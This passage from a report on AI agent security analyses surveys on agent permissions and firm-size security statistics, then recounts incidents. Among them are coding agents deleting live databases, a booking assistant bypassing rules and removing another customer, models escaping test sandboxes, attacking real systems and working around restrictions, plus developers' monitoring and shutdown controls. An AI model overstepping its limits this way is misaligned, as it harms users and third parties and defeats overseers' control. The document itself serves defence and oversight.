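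The least-privilege group was probably small. If the two groups make up the whole sample, the overall incident rate of 59% implies that about 146 companies were over-privileged and 59 were not. Only about 10 of those 59 would have had an incident. Five more companies with incidents would have raised the group's rate to 25% and reduced the ratio from 4.5 to 3. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

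Even a precise ratio would not show that excess access caused the incidents. Suppose one company has 200 agents changing its live systems and another has two that search documents. The first will tend to grant more access and also has far more opportunities for something to go wrong. Narrowing its agents' permissions might lower its incident rate, but not necessarily to the second company's level.

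Such a comparison does not establish cause. In Teleport's own data, companies that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others, but confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents. Pitts suggests that the confident companies are more likely to have deployed complex agents that they have not yet secured. The same explanation could account for much of the difference between companies with broad and narrow access.

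The order of events is also uncertain. The same person reported both the agent's access and the incident, so the incident could have influenced how they described the access. A manager whose agent has just deleted a database is more likely to conclude that it had too much access than a manager whose agent had the same permissions but caused no accident. A company may also have tightened its permissions after an incident, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

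InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* notes that Teleport considered other explanations, including the AI's sophistication and the organisation's maturity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence. Access may still not be the cause, because Teleport's published comparisons do not match companies by the number of agents they run or the work those agents do. Industry might matter too, since Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports an incident rate of 84% in financial services.

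Narrower access probably does prevent some incidents, but experiments such as the tests of Progent are much better evidence for this than Teleport's survey. Researchers could estimate the effect in ordinary companies by narrowing permissions for some randomly chosen teams first and comparing their incidents with those of teams still waiting for the change.

### Weaknesses that the surveys share

The sponsors gain from alarming results. Dasher, Cequence's vice-president of marketing, moves from EMA's figures to the company's own product for controlling agents, and Teleport and Okta also recommend the kind of system they sell. A sponsor can influence the results without inventing answers, by choosing the questions, counting near misses as incidents and putting the worst figure in the headline. The alliance's arrangement with Zenity limits such influence on the analysis but not on the questionnaire.

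None of the sponsors describes a random sample of companies. People interested in agent security are probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it, perhaps because their company takes the subject seriously or has just had a problem. These reasons would push the results in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which was stronger. Some sponsors also exclude companies by design. Rubrik, a data-security vendor, supported an Economist Enterprise study of 804 senior managers, all at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue and agents already in operation.

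National comparisons are based on very few people. Okta reports that German security chiefs are the most confident in their oversight of agents but that 58% of them rate their governance at one of the two lowest levels. Germans made up 8.5% of the sample, or about 26 people, so one person's answer changes a German result by almost four percentage points.

Respondents may also not know what their agents did. In EMA's survey, 47% lacked an automated central inventory of agents, and 46% could not easily produce a complete record for an agent. Yet only 1% were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope. Just over a third reported no known case, though some of them may have had one without noticing. Seven organisations usually first learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner.

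For these reasons, a figure such as EMA's 33% can't serve as an estimate for all companies. A random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for who agreed to take part, what they knew or how EMA phrased the question.

### The gap between confidence and control

When researchers ask people a general question about confidence and then a specific one about controls, far fewer can identify the control than say they are confident. This pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

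| Survey | General confidence | Specific control or finding |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | 94% confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% give new agents only the access they need |
| Illumio | 84% claim visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action |
| Syskit | 91% confident that they can see active agents and what these can reach | 22% have a formal policy on agents' access |
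| Token Security | 68% highly confident in their visibility into agents | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year |

An unrepresentative sample can't explain these differences, because each comparison uses the same respondents. In EMA's survey, at least 61% must have been confident that their agents had no excess access but did not give new agents least privilege. In the Token Security survey, at least half were highly confident in their visibility yet had discovered an unknown agent. Respondents have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own company, so the weaknesses they report deserve more weight than the confidence they express.

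Part of the gap comes from comparing an easy question with a hard one. EMA's 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. A Syskit respondent could see every agent on a screen without having a formal policy, and discovering an unknown agent may give a respondent reason to be more confident afterwards. Sponsors can also choose to publish the most striking pairs of figures. Okta found much less confidence when it asked security executives about specific statements. Of those surveyed, 47% said they could identify all their agents, 46% said they could control what these accessed and 45% said they could authorise what individual agents did. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with these statements.

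Still, a difference of 61 points is too large to be explained by wording alone. Randolph Barr, Cequence's head of security, told Alger that such confidence is usually based on compliance. A company has a policy, employees agree to follow it, and managers assume that the agents are safe. Cequence sells enforcement tools and has an interest in this explanation, but it is also consistent with EMA's finding that nearly a third of companies require unique identities without consistently enforcing the rule.

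Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara gives a more practical reason. He says companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. So they postpone the limits until they understand the agent better, and "that day rarely comes". In Illumio's survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

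## How security differs between large and small firms

The published surveys of agents do not compare large firms with small ones, but official statistics on ordinary security do. They show how many firms of each size restrict accounts, keep logs and plan for an attack. This evidence is indirect, but a company that has never limited its employees' accounts probably won't be careful with an agent's.

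### A random sample of UK businesses

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission an annual survey of businesses' cyber security. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It chose the firms at random and weighted their answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* contrasts this method with surveys that leave out small organisations or collect answers only online.

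In these statistics, a micro firm has 1 to 9 employees, a small one 10 to 49, a medium one 50 to 249, and a large one 250 or more. A dash in the table means DSIT's main report gives no figure.

| Practice | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal incident response plan | 21% | – | 57% | 76% |
| Board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
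| Formal policy on cyber security | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Two-factor login | 43% | – | 79% | 90% |

Some of these differences are less serious than they look. A three-person firm may have no board, and its owner can know whom to call without a written plan. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, is a fairer comparison because it protects an account equally well in a firm of any size. More than half of micro firms do not require it for any network or application.

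Only 155 large firms took part, so their figures have a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points. The gap between micro and large firms is at least 36 points in every row, which is far too large to be due to chance.

DSIT estimates that the 43% of businesses reporting a breach or attack represent about 612,000 firms, which implies a total of around 1.4 million. Most British businesses are micro firms, so the national averages are usually close to the micro-firm figures. A typical British company is therefore much smaller than any firm in EMA's survey on AI agents, which included only firms with at least 1,000 employees.

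The gap is not closing steadily. The share of micro firms using two-factor login rose from 35% to 43% over the year, but small firms lost the previous year's gains. The share of small firms with a formal policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share that had done a risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%.

### Who can get in, and who keeps a record

Restricting administrator rights to particular users is the control in DSIT's survey closest to least privilege, and 73% of all businesses and 96% of large ones use it. The control is coarse, because a firm with only two administrators can still let every other employee, or an agent using an employee's account, open all its customer records.

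Fewer businesses monitor users' activity. DSIT puts the share at 30% in its summary and 33% in its detailed results. On a broader measure that also counts firms with security monitoring tools, the share is 48% of all businesses, 80% of medium ones and 91% of large ones.

Spain's national statistics institute, INE, asked firms whether they kept logs in its *Survey on the use of ICT and E-commerce in companies 2023-2024*. The survey covers firms with ten or more employees in the first quarter of 2024, apart from those in finance and a few other sectors. INE gives most percentages as a share of firms with at least one security measure. The table shows shares of all firms, calculated by multiplying each INE figure by the share of firms with at least one measure. For example, 90.3% of small firms had at least one measure and 31.5% of those kept logs, or 28% of all small firms.

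| Measure in Spain, early 2024 | 10–49 employees | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of access to the network | 60% | 79% | 94% |
| Log files kept for analysis after an incident | 28% | 55% | 83% |
| Two-factor login | 26% | 50% | 78% |
| System that detects suspicious activity | 31% | 54% | 81% |

In INE's figures, about twice as many small firms controlled access to their network as kept logs for use after an incident. The gap between small and large firms was also wider for logs (55 percentage points) than for network access (34). A firm that keeps no logs has nowhere to send an agent's records, so if that pattern carries over to agents, small firms will more often have some limit on an agent than a usable audit trail.

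Spain appears to be fairly typical of the European Union. EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024) reprints results from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that 65% of EU businesses controlled access to their network and 84% required strong passwords. The Spanish figures, converted in the same way, are 64% and 83%. All these figures are from 2024, when far fewer companies had agents.

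### Seven businesses in a hundred

DSIT's latest survey, which added questions about AI, found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of doing so, and 6% were actively considering it. Of this combined 31%, about a quarter had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. That works out to about 7% of all businesses.

That number is low partly because 45% of businesses regard AI as irrelevant to their work. The 24% somewhat understates how common such practices are among firms that use AI, because it also covers firms that are only considering it. But even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters, so at least about two thirds of UK businesses with AI tools had no specific security practices for them in late 2025. Of the firms using or considering AI, 38% planned to introduce some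 within a year and 31% had no such plans.

DSIT did not ask about agents, so a firm could count as having a security practice whether it forbids staff to paste customer data into a chatbot or gives an agent a credential that expires after ten minutes. One small utility or manufacturing firm told interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. The share of businesses that limit an agent's permissions is unknown but presumably well below 7%.

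AI adoption is higher among larger firms, at 39% of medium and 45% of large ones. DSIT's main report doesn't break down AI security practices by firm size, so it doesn't show whether large firms also manage AI better. They probably do, since they lead in almost every other practice.

### Surveys of small firms that look very different

An American survey of small businesses reports much higher rates of AI use and two-factor login than those for UK businesses of all sizes. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), which the non-profit developed with the US cyber agency CISA, covers 1,000 leaders in ten industries. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026) reports that 87.3% of these firms use AI and 86.8% have two-factor login, compared with 21% and 47% in the UK.

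The American survey's sample is a more likely reason for the differences than its later date. It includes firms with between two and a thousand people, many of which DSIT would call large. AI use has grown quickly, but the later date can't explain the difference in two-factor login, which has been widely available for years. *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) describes a similar result from Pax8, which sells cloud software through IT providers. In Pax8's survey of more than 400 leaders of small American businesses, 61% used AI in their daily operations. Leaders interested in technology may be more willing to answer such a survey.

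Comparisons within the American survey are more reliable because they involve the same firms. Although 86.8% of firms had two-factor login, only 51.1% required it for all key business accounts. Similarly, 88.4% of firms had backups, but only 61.4% had tested them. About half as many firms had formal guidelines for using AI (45.6%) as used it. Many firms had the tools but had not finished setting them up, which resembles the gap between confidence and control in the surveys of agents.

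Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, 20% had adopted no AI, compared with 2.3% of the largest firms. SecureWorld rightly observes that such caution is not the same as governance. A firm without AI agents avoids the risk of misconfiguring one, but it may be no better prepared when it adopts one.

Surveys also differ in what they call "small". The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) compares employers of more than 100,000 people with "small" ones of 1,000 or fewer. In response to geopolitical tension, 70% of the largest employers had increased their focus on threat intelligence, compared with 30% of the small ones. The Forum also found that 64% of organisations assess the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year before. That figure would greatly overstate how many ordinary British firms do so.

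### Nobody whose job it is

The best-documented cause of the gap is a shortage of specialists. DSIT asked each business for the person most responsible for cyber security and recorded their job title. In micro firms, that person was most often the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%), and only 3% of these respondents had a specific IT role. In small firms, it was most often a general office manager (26%). In about four in ten large firms, it was an IT director, manager or technician. These titles only show who answered, but the pattern has stayed much the same from year to year.

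In Spain, 33.6% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in the first quarter of 2026, while 15.4% employed an IT specialist, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026). Even if every firm with a specialist used AI, more than half of the firms using AI had no specialist on staff, though many probably paid an outside company.

Small firms also do less to build the skills they lack. In 2024, 73% of large EU businesses trained staff in IT skills, compared with 21% of small and medium-sized ones (Eurostat, 2025). One owner of a British micro firm told DSIT's interviewers that they had asked their grandchildren for recommendations, but that the grandchildren "go too deep".

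A small firm without a security specialist could probably follow an instruction to switch on two-factor login. Restricting an agent is harder because someone has to work out which folders and tools its job requires and how much money it needs to spend. A specialist has done this before for employees and ordinary programs, but an office manager would have to learn it just for one agent, alongside other work.

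### Money, and small losses

Cost matters too, but there is less evidence for it, and most of it comes from interviews. In DSIT's in-depth interviews with 44 organisations, smaller ones in particular described pressure on their budgets. A small health and social care business said it could not just hand over "18 grand" for new computers.

Answers about insurance suggest that price is often not the main obstacle. Among businesses without cover for cyber attacks, 39% did not know that such insurance existed, 34% said it was not a budget priority, and 19% found it too expensive. Many basic controls also cost nothing to buy, such as requiring two-factor login when a firm's email service already offers it, but they do take staff time.

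A small firm may also have little financial reason to act. DSIT asked businesses that had noticed a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost. Half of micro and small firms said it had cost nothing, and three quarters put the cost at £190 or less. If a security service costs £50 a month, an owner who lost £100 to a fraudulent email in one year would pay six times that amount to prevent it. The service would cost less than the loss for the 5% of firms that lost £4,000 or more, but most owners have not had a loss that large. This may help explain why 30% of micro firms gave cyber security a low priority, while none of the large firms in the sample did.

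Past losses are a poor guide to how much money an agent could lose. Most reported attacks were phishing, which works only if an employee falls for a deceptive message. An agent allowed to make payments can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks. A firm that has never lost more than £190 could lose far more in an afternoon if it set no limit on the agent's payments.

### When an outside company runs the IT

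Many firms without specialists hire them from outside. In DSIT's survey, 44% of micro, 64% of small and 70% of medium firms had an external cyber security provider, compared with 42% of large firms. Large firms probably need one less often because they have their own experts.

Outsourcing may well make a firm more secure, and does not in itself make it less so. Some providers monitor their customers' systems at night, when a firm's only IT employee would be asleep. A medium-sized construction company said that its provider finds and repairs weaknesses. Other providers push their customers to test their defences or apply for a security certificate.

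A business that relies on an outside IT provider may not know what its protection covers. The chief executive of one small business said that its IT provider "ultimately" has the final say. Across all businesses, 22% of respondents did not know whether their firm had any insurance against cyber attacks, even though DSIT had asked for the person most responsible for security. A contract to look after laptops and passwords doesn't necessarily cover an agent that a salesperson connects to the company mailbox, and the provider can restrict that agent only if somebody mentions it.

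### Weak pressure from outside

A firm may improve its security because someone else requires it. For British firms, the usual requirement is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and updates. Its section on user access is a reasonable starting point for restricting an AI agent, though it does not set out how to do so.

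Only 11% of businesses require their suppliers to hold a security certificate or meet a recognised standard, but among large firms the share almost doubled in a year, from 21% to 41%. One large property company now accepts new suppliers only if they have Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version of the Cyber Essentials certificate, which involves an outside technical check. During the same year, the share of small firms with Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12%. That rise is consistent with growing demand from large customers, and one small technology firm said it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". Businesses that sell to the public, such as hairdressers and village garages, will rarely face that demand.

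Micro firms were less likely than large firms to have an insurance policy specifically for cyber security (8% compared with 32%). More micro firms (37%) had cyber cover as part of a wider policy. One charity said that insurance without Cyber Essentials would be "prohibitively expensive", which suggests that insurers can influence their customers' security.

The government mostly offers advice. It has a guide for small businesses, but only 13% of micro firms and 17% of small ones had heard of it. Among businesses that remembered any of the government's guidance, 46% had done nothing in response. Regulation may have more effect. In finance and insurance, where rules are strict, 53% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 25% overall. Financial firms also have more worth stealing and more money for security, so regulation may explain only part of the difference.

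A shortage of skilled staff probably matters most for agent security, because someone has to decide what an agent may do even when a firm can afford more protection or its customers insist on it.

### What suppliers can and can't fix

Software suppliers could do some of this work for every customer at once, and many firms already rely on them to do so. In a DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when choosing new software because they bought from established companies. These firms are likely to use the supplier's default settings as their security policy.

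The features that would help most with agents are permission controls, audit logs and central login, which lets a company open and close all its accounts in one place.

| Feature | A safe default | What the customer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Central login | Two-factor login for every person; a separate identity for every agent | Who should have an account, and when to close it |
| Permission controls | Read-only access to one folder until the customer allows more | Which data and actions the job needs |
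| Audit log | Recording from the first day, in a store the agent can't change | Who reads the log, and how long to keep it |

Safe defaults should help firms that have a control but have only partly set it up. In the American survey, 35.7% of firms required two-factor login only for some accounts. If suppliers made it compulsory, those firms would have it on every account for those suppliers' products without doing anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub already choose whether a sandbox or firewall for their coding agents is on by default, and suppliers could also set defaults for payment limits and expiry dates.

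Price can keep small firms from getting some security controls. Suppliers often include central login and audit logs only in business or enterprise plans, and many small firms use cheaper ones. SecureWorld reports that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot dominate in firms of every size, and that free versions typically have weaker guarantees about data than business versions.

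A minimum number of users can make the better plan especially expensive for a small firm. In an invented example, a basic plan costs £25 per person each month, and a plan with audit logs costs £40 and requires paying for at least 50 users. A company with 200 employees would pay 60% more for the logs. A company with 12 employees would go from £300 to £2,000 a month, or about £167 per person. Its owner could sensibly refuse, but the firm would then have no record of what its agent did.

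The cost of storage does not justify a price like that. At about 200 kilobytes a task, a small firm whose agent completed 20 tasks a day would produce about 1.5 gigabytes of records a year. Suppliers have other costs, such as helping customers search the records, but a basic log would be cheap enough to include in every plan. Governments and large customers could reasonably press suppliers to include one.

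A customer can also ignore what a product lacks. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that it had recently bought new software for managing customer relationships, even though one employee had pointed out that it did not support two-factor login. Better defaults also don't help firms that build their own AI tools. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that small and medium-sized businesses are building them without the right controls.

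Managed services can do more than default settings because a person at the provider can set up the agent, read the log and react to an alarm. They also concentrate risk. If one provider holds administrator accounts at 100 small firms, a thief who takes over the provider's login could reach all 100, including any agents the provider manages. Default settings carry a similar risk, because a careless change to one reaches every customer that has not chosen a different setting.

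Few small firms could notice such a problem, since only 12% of micro firms and 22% of small ones review the risks from their immediate suppliers. The provider can reduce the danger by using a separate, short-lived credential with narrow permissions for each customer, so that a stolen login gives access to only one firm. A good managed service is probably still safer for most small firms than leaving the settings to whoever runs the office. But these firms need a way to recognise a good service, and a certificate that covered the provider's access to customers' systems would help them more than another guide.

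### Large firms have more to defend

Large firms have better controls but are more likely to report breaches and attacks. In DSIT's survey, 69% of large firms had noticed one in the past year, compared with 42% of micro firms. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had targeted 7% of large firms and 1% of businesses overall. Staff had accessed files or networks without authorisation, sometimes by accident, at 6% of large firms and 1% of businesses overall.

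These rates do not show that large firms are less secure. DSIT counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. A company with thousands of mailboxes will receive more fraudulent emails than one with five. DSIT also notes that small firms may miss attacks because they monitor less.

Headcount alone would predict a much bigger difference between small and large firms. If every employee were equally likely to bring an attack to the firm's attention, and this happened in 42% of firms with five employees, it would happen in almost every firm with 250. The actual figure for large firms is 69%. Their filters may stop many messages before anyone sees them, or the person answering the survey may never hear about most attacks.

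The Spanish statistics show the same pattern for a different set of events. Security incidents affected 14% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 36% of those with 250 or more, but three quarters of the affected firms had lost a service because hardware or software failed. Employees unintentionally disclosed confidential data at only about 0.7% of all small firms and 2.7% of all large ones, based on INE's figures. An agent with too much access could cause the same kind of accident, and large firms have more opportunities for it because they have more systems and data.

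Large firms also have more AI. In the American survey, firms with 501 to 1,000 employees had built it more deeply into their existing software than smaller firms. Large firms have better general security, but they do not yet fully control their agents. Most of the companies in the EMA survey that Mascellino described had seen an agent act outside its scope. Even in ordinary security, about a quarter of large British firms have no formal incident response plan, and more than half do not review their immediate suppliers.

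However, a large firm can usually absorb a loss more easily. Among businesses where a breach had an outcome, such as lost money or data, the costliest 10% of cases cost at least £10,000 for micro and small firms and at least £83,600 for medium and large ones. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 47 firms. A £10,000 loss is £2,000 per employee for a company of five people, while an £83,600 loss is about £334 per employee for a company of 250.

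## Incidents and outside reviews at large and small firms

Unlike surveys and official statistics, incident reports can describe step by step how an agent, or someone who has stolen its credentials, does harm. Some of the best-documented recent cases involve a start-up, Amazon, a sales software supplier, a gym's booking system, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A start-up's database

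PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and backups. The founder described the deletion the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by using a token it had found to delete a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such a deletion, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, and one request deleted them in nine seconds.

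The outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone, but The Verge later noted the data was recovered.

Three controls were missing. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume, and backups stored elsewhere would have survived the deletion. Railway could also have asked for confirmation before deleting anything. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that Railway's system let a single unconfirmed request delete a volume and its backups. PocketOS could have moved its backups without a security specialist, but it could have used a narrower token only if Railway offered one, and only Railway could add the confirmation step.

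Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. That view is convenient for a customer who chose the supplier and whose own token the agent found, but the details support it. The agent's written "confession", mentioned in Crane's title, is weaker evidence. The Verge advises caution because some of the account comes from the chatbot, but the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups do not depend on its explanation.

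Cursor offers a sandbox without network access, which would have stopped the request to Railway. However, developers who work with hosted services often have to let an agent connect to those services, and then the token's permissions are the main limit on what the agent can do there.

### Amazon's engineer and the second approval

A much larger company had made a similar mistake four months earlier. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon said the event affected one service in parts of mainland China.

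Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave the tools the user's permissions. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A second person would normally approve such a change, but the engineers had not asked for approval. These details come from *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's report.

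Amazon disputed the newspaper's account. A spokesperson called the disruption brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to The Standard. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to defend it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers wanted 80% of employees to use Kiro every week. Even if Amazon is right, the case supports limiting agents' access, because an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted the environment.

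Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The engineer who started the task then makes the decision, and wants the task finished. A second engineer has less reason to hurry and may ask why fixing a fault requires deleting the whole environment. AWS later made reviews mandatory and added training, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*.

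Narrower permissions would not have prevented a later problem at Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported in March on several outages there. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The agent needed only permission to read the wiki, and the engineer made the change.

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent's supplier

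Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to each company's Salesforce records. In August 2025, thieves stole these tokens and used them to copy the records, which did not require a mistake by Drift's model.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The thieves begin copying Salesforce data, if not earlier |
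| 9 August | They open a small number of Google mailboxes connected to Drift |
| 18 August | Last day of the Salesforce thefts that Google first reported |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts the Salesforce connections and announces a "security issue" |
| 26 August | Google warns publicly that thieves have used stolen tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft also affected Drift's email connection |

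In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to log in again but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who read only that notice had no reason to check its records for missing data until Google's warning six days later.

The thieves also took refresh tokens, according to Paganini (2025) in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*. They could use these to renew their access, so a short expiry on the access tokens alone would have given little protection. At least 12 days passed between the first known theft and the day Salesloft cut the connections. A limit on how much data each connection could export, or an alarm when Drift copied far more than usual, might have reduced the loss.

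A Google analyst said in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. The thieves used a program to repeat the theft at each one. A company could have managed its employees' accounts well and still lost data, because it had authorised one supplier's agent.

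The thieves searched the stolen records for other secrets, including keys to Amazon's cloud, so customers had to do more than reconnect Drift. The security company Wiz advised them to replace every credential for every outside application connected to Drift. A firm can manage this if it has a current list of its connections and someone to work through it. A small firm might first have to find out which connections an employee had set up, perhaps years earlier.

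Salesforce disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products, according to the security company Field Effect. This stopped further theft through those connections, but customers could no longer use them for legitimate work.

### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved either method. The Australian Signals Directorate published advice about the case the next day (ASD, 2026).

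ASD did not describe the assistant's exact access. An ordinary customer's login should not allow either action, so the booking system probably failed to check what the assistant was allowed to do. Many websites hide an option from customers but still accept the request if a program sends it. People seldom notice this gap, but an agent looking for any way to finish its task may find and use it.

The assistant's user could have required approval before each change, as ASD recommends when an agent may affect other people. But the approval request would have needed to mention the other customer, because "Book the Tuesday class?" would have seemed harmless.

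Neither the gym nor the customer on the waiting list had chosen to use an agent. ASD therefore also advises online service providers to scan their software for vulnerabilities and check users' identities properly. A small gym usually rents its booking software, so it can do little of this itself and depends on the supplier to repair the fault.

### When AI developers test their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more security expertise than a start-up or a gym, but they also give agents unusually dangerous work. They test whether their models can break into computer systems, sometimes after removing safeguards that customers' versions have. These tests depend heavily on the sandbox to contain the models.

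On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in an isolated environment, but the outside organisation running it had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. In one case, 15 real systems installed a software package from the test, which let Claude obtain and use a security company's credentials. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise (Fortune (2026)).

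Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had made sure that the sandbox was closed, and no monitor stepped in when the models reached real systems. The test instructions also told Claude that it had no internet access, so it may have mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

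That misunderstanding does not fully explain its behaviour. In a September follow-up, Anthropic changed the record of one test to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, still attacked them, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack. Even so, the result is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model.

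Anthropic paused the tests and made several changes:

- A monitor now blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers should check that the sandbox has no internet access before every test, and keep keys outside it.
- Instructions should be commands ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
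- Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline.

The last two steps cost almost nothing, and a small firm could copy them today. The rest of the response cost far more. In April, Anthropic had begun a wider security effort, in which it reduced standing access to customer data and to the files that make up its models, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more people than many medium-sized firms employ. Anthropic admits that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

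Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or found a way around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than that seen in July, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems.

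These cases help show how an agent responds to an outright refusal, which Yang and colleagues' experiments left open. In most of the October cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A company that blocks one route should therefore assume that its agent may try others, which makes the record of refused requests one of the most useful parts of an audit trail.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

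During an evaluation, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a properly sealed sandbox, so checking the settings before the test would not have prevented the escape. The incident involved a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and expanded its security logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

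The problem continued after these changes. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment for weaknesses.

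A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering all research work in which models produce output. Output also stops if the system itself fails, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, and noticing the problem can take much longer. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work (Fortune (2026)). The November rules remove this delay in one important case. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

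An ordinary company with two or three agents can do without a system like Control Room, but it needs to know which credential to revoke and have someone available to revoke it. Most of the security executives in Okta's survey said this would take them hours or longer.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Most of these details come from companies describing their own failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, gave a rare outside opinion in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Part of Anthropic's case concerns control over agents inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring, sandboxes and software that blocks actions.

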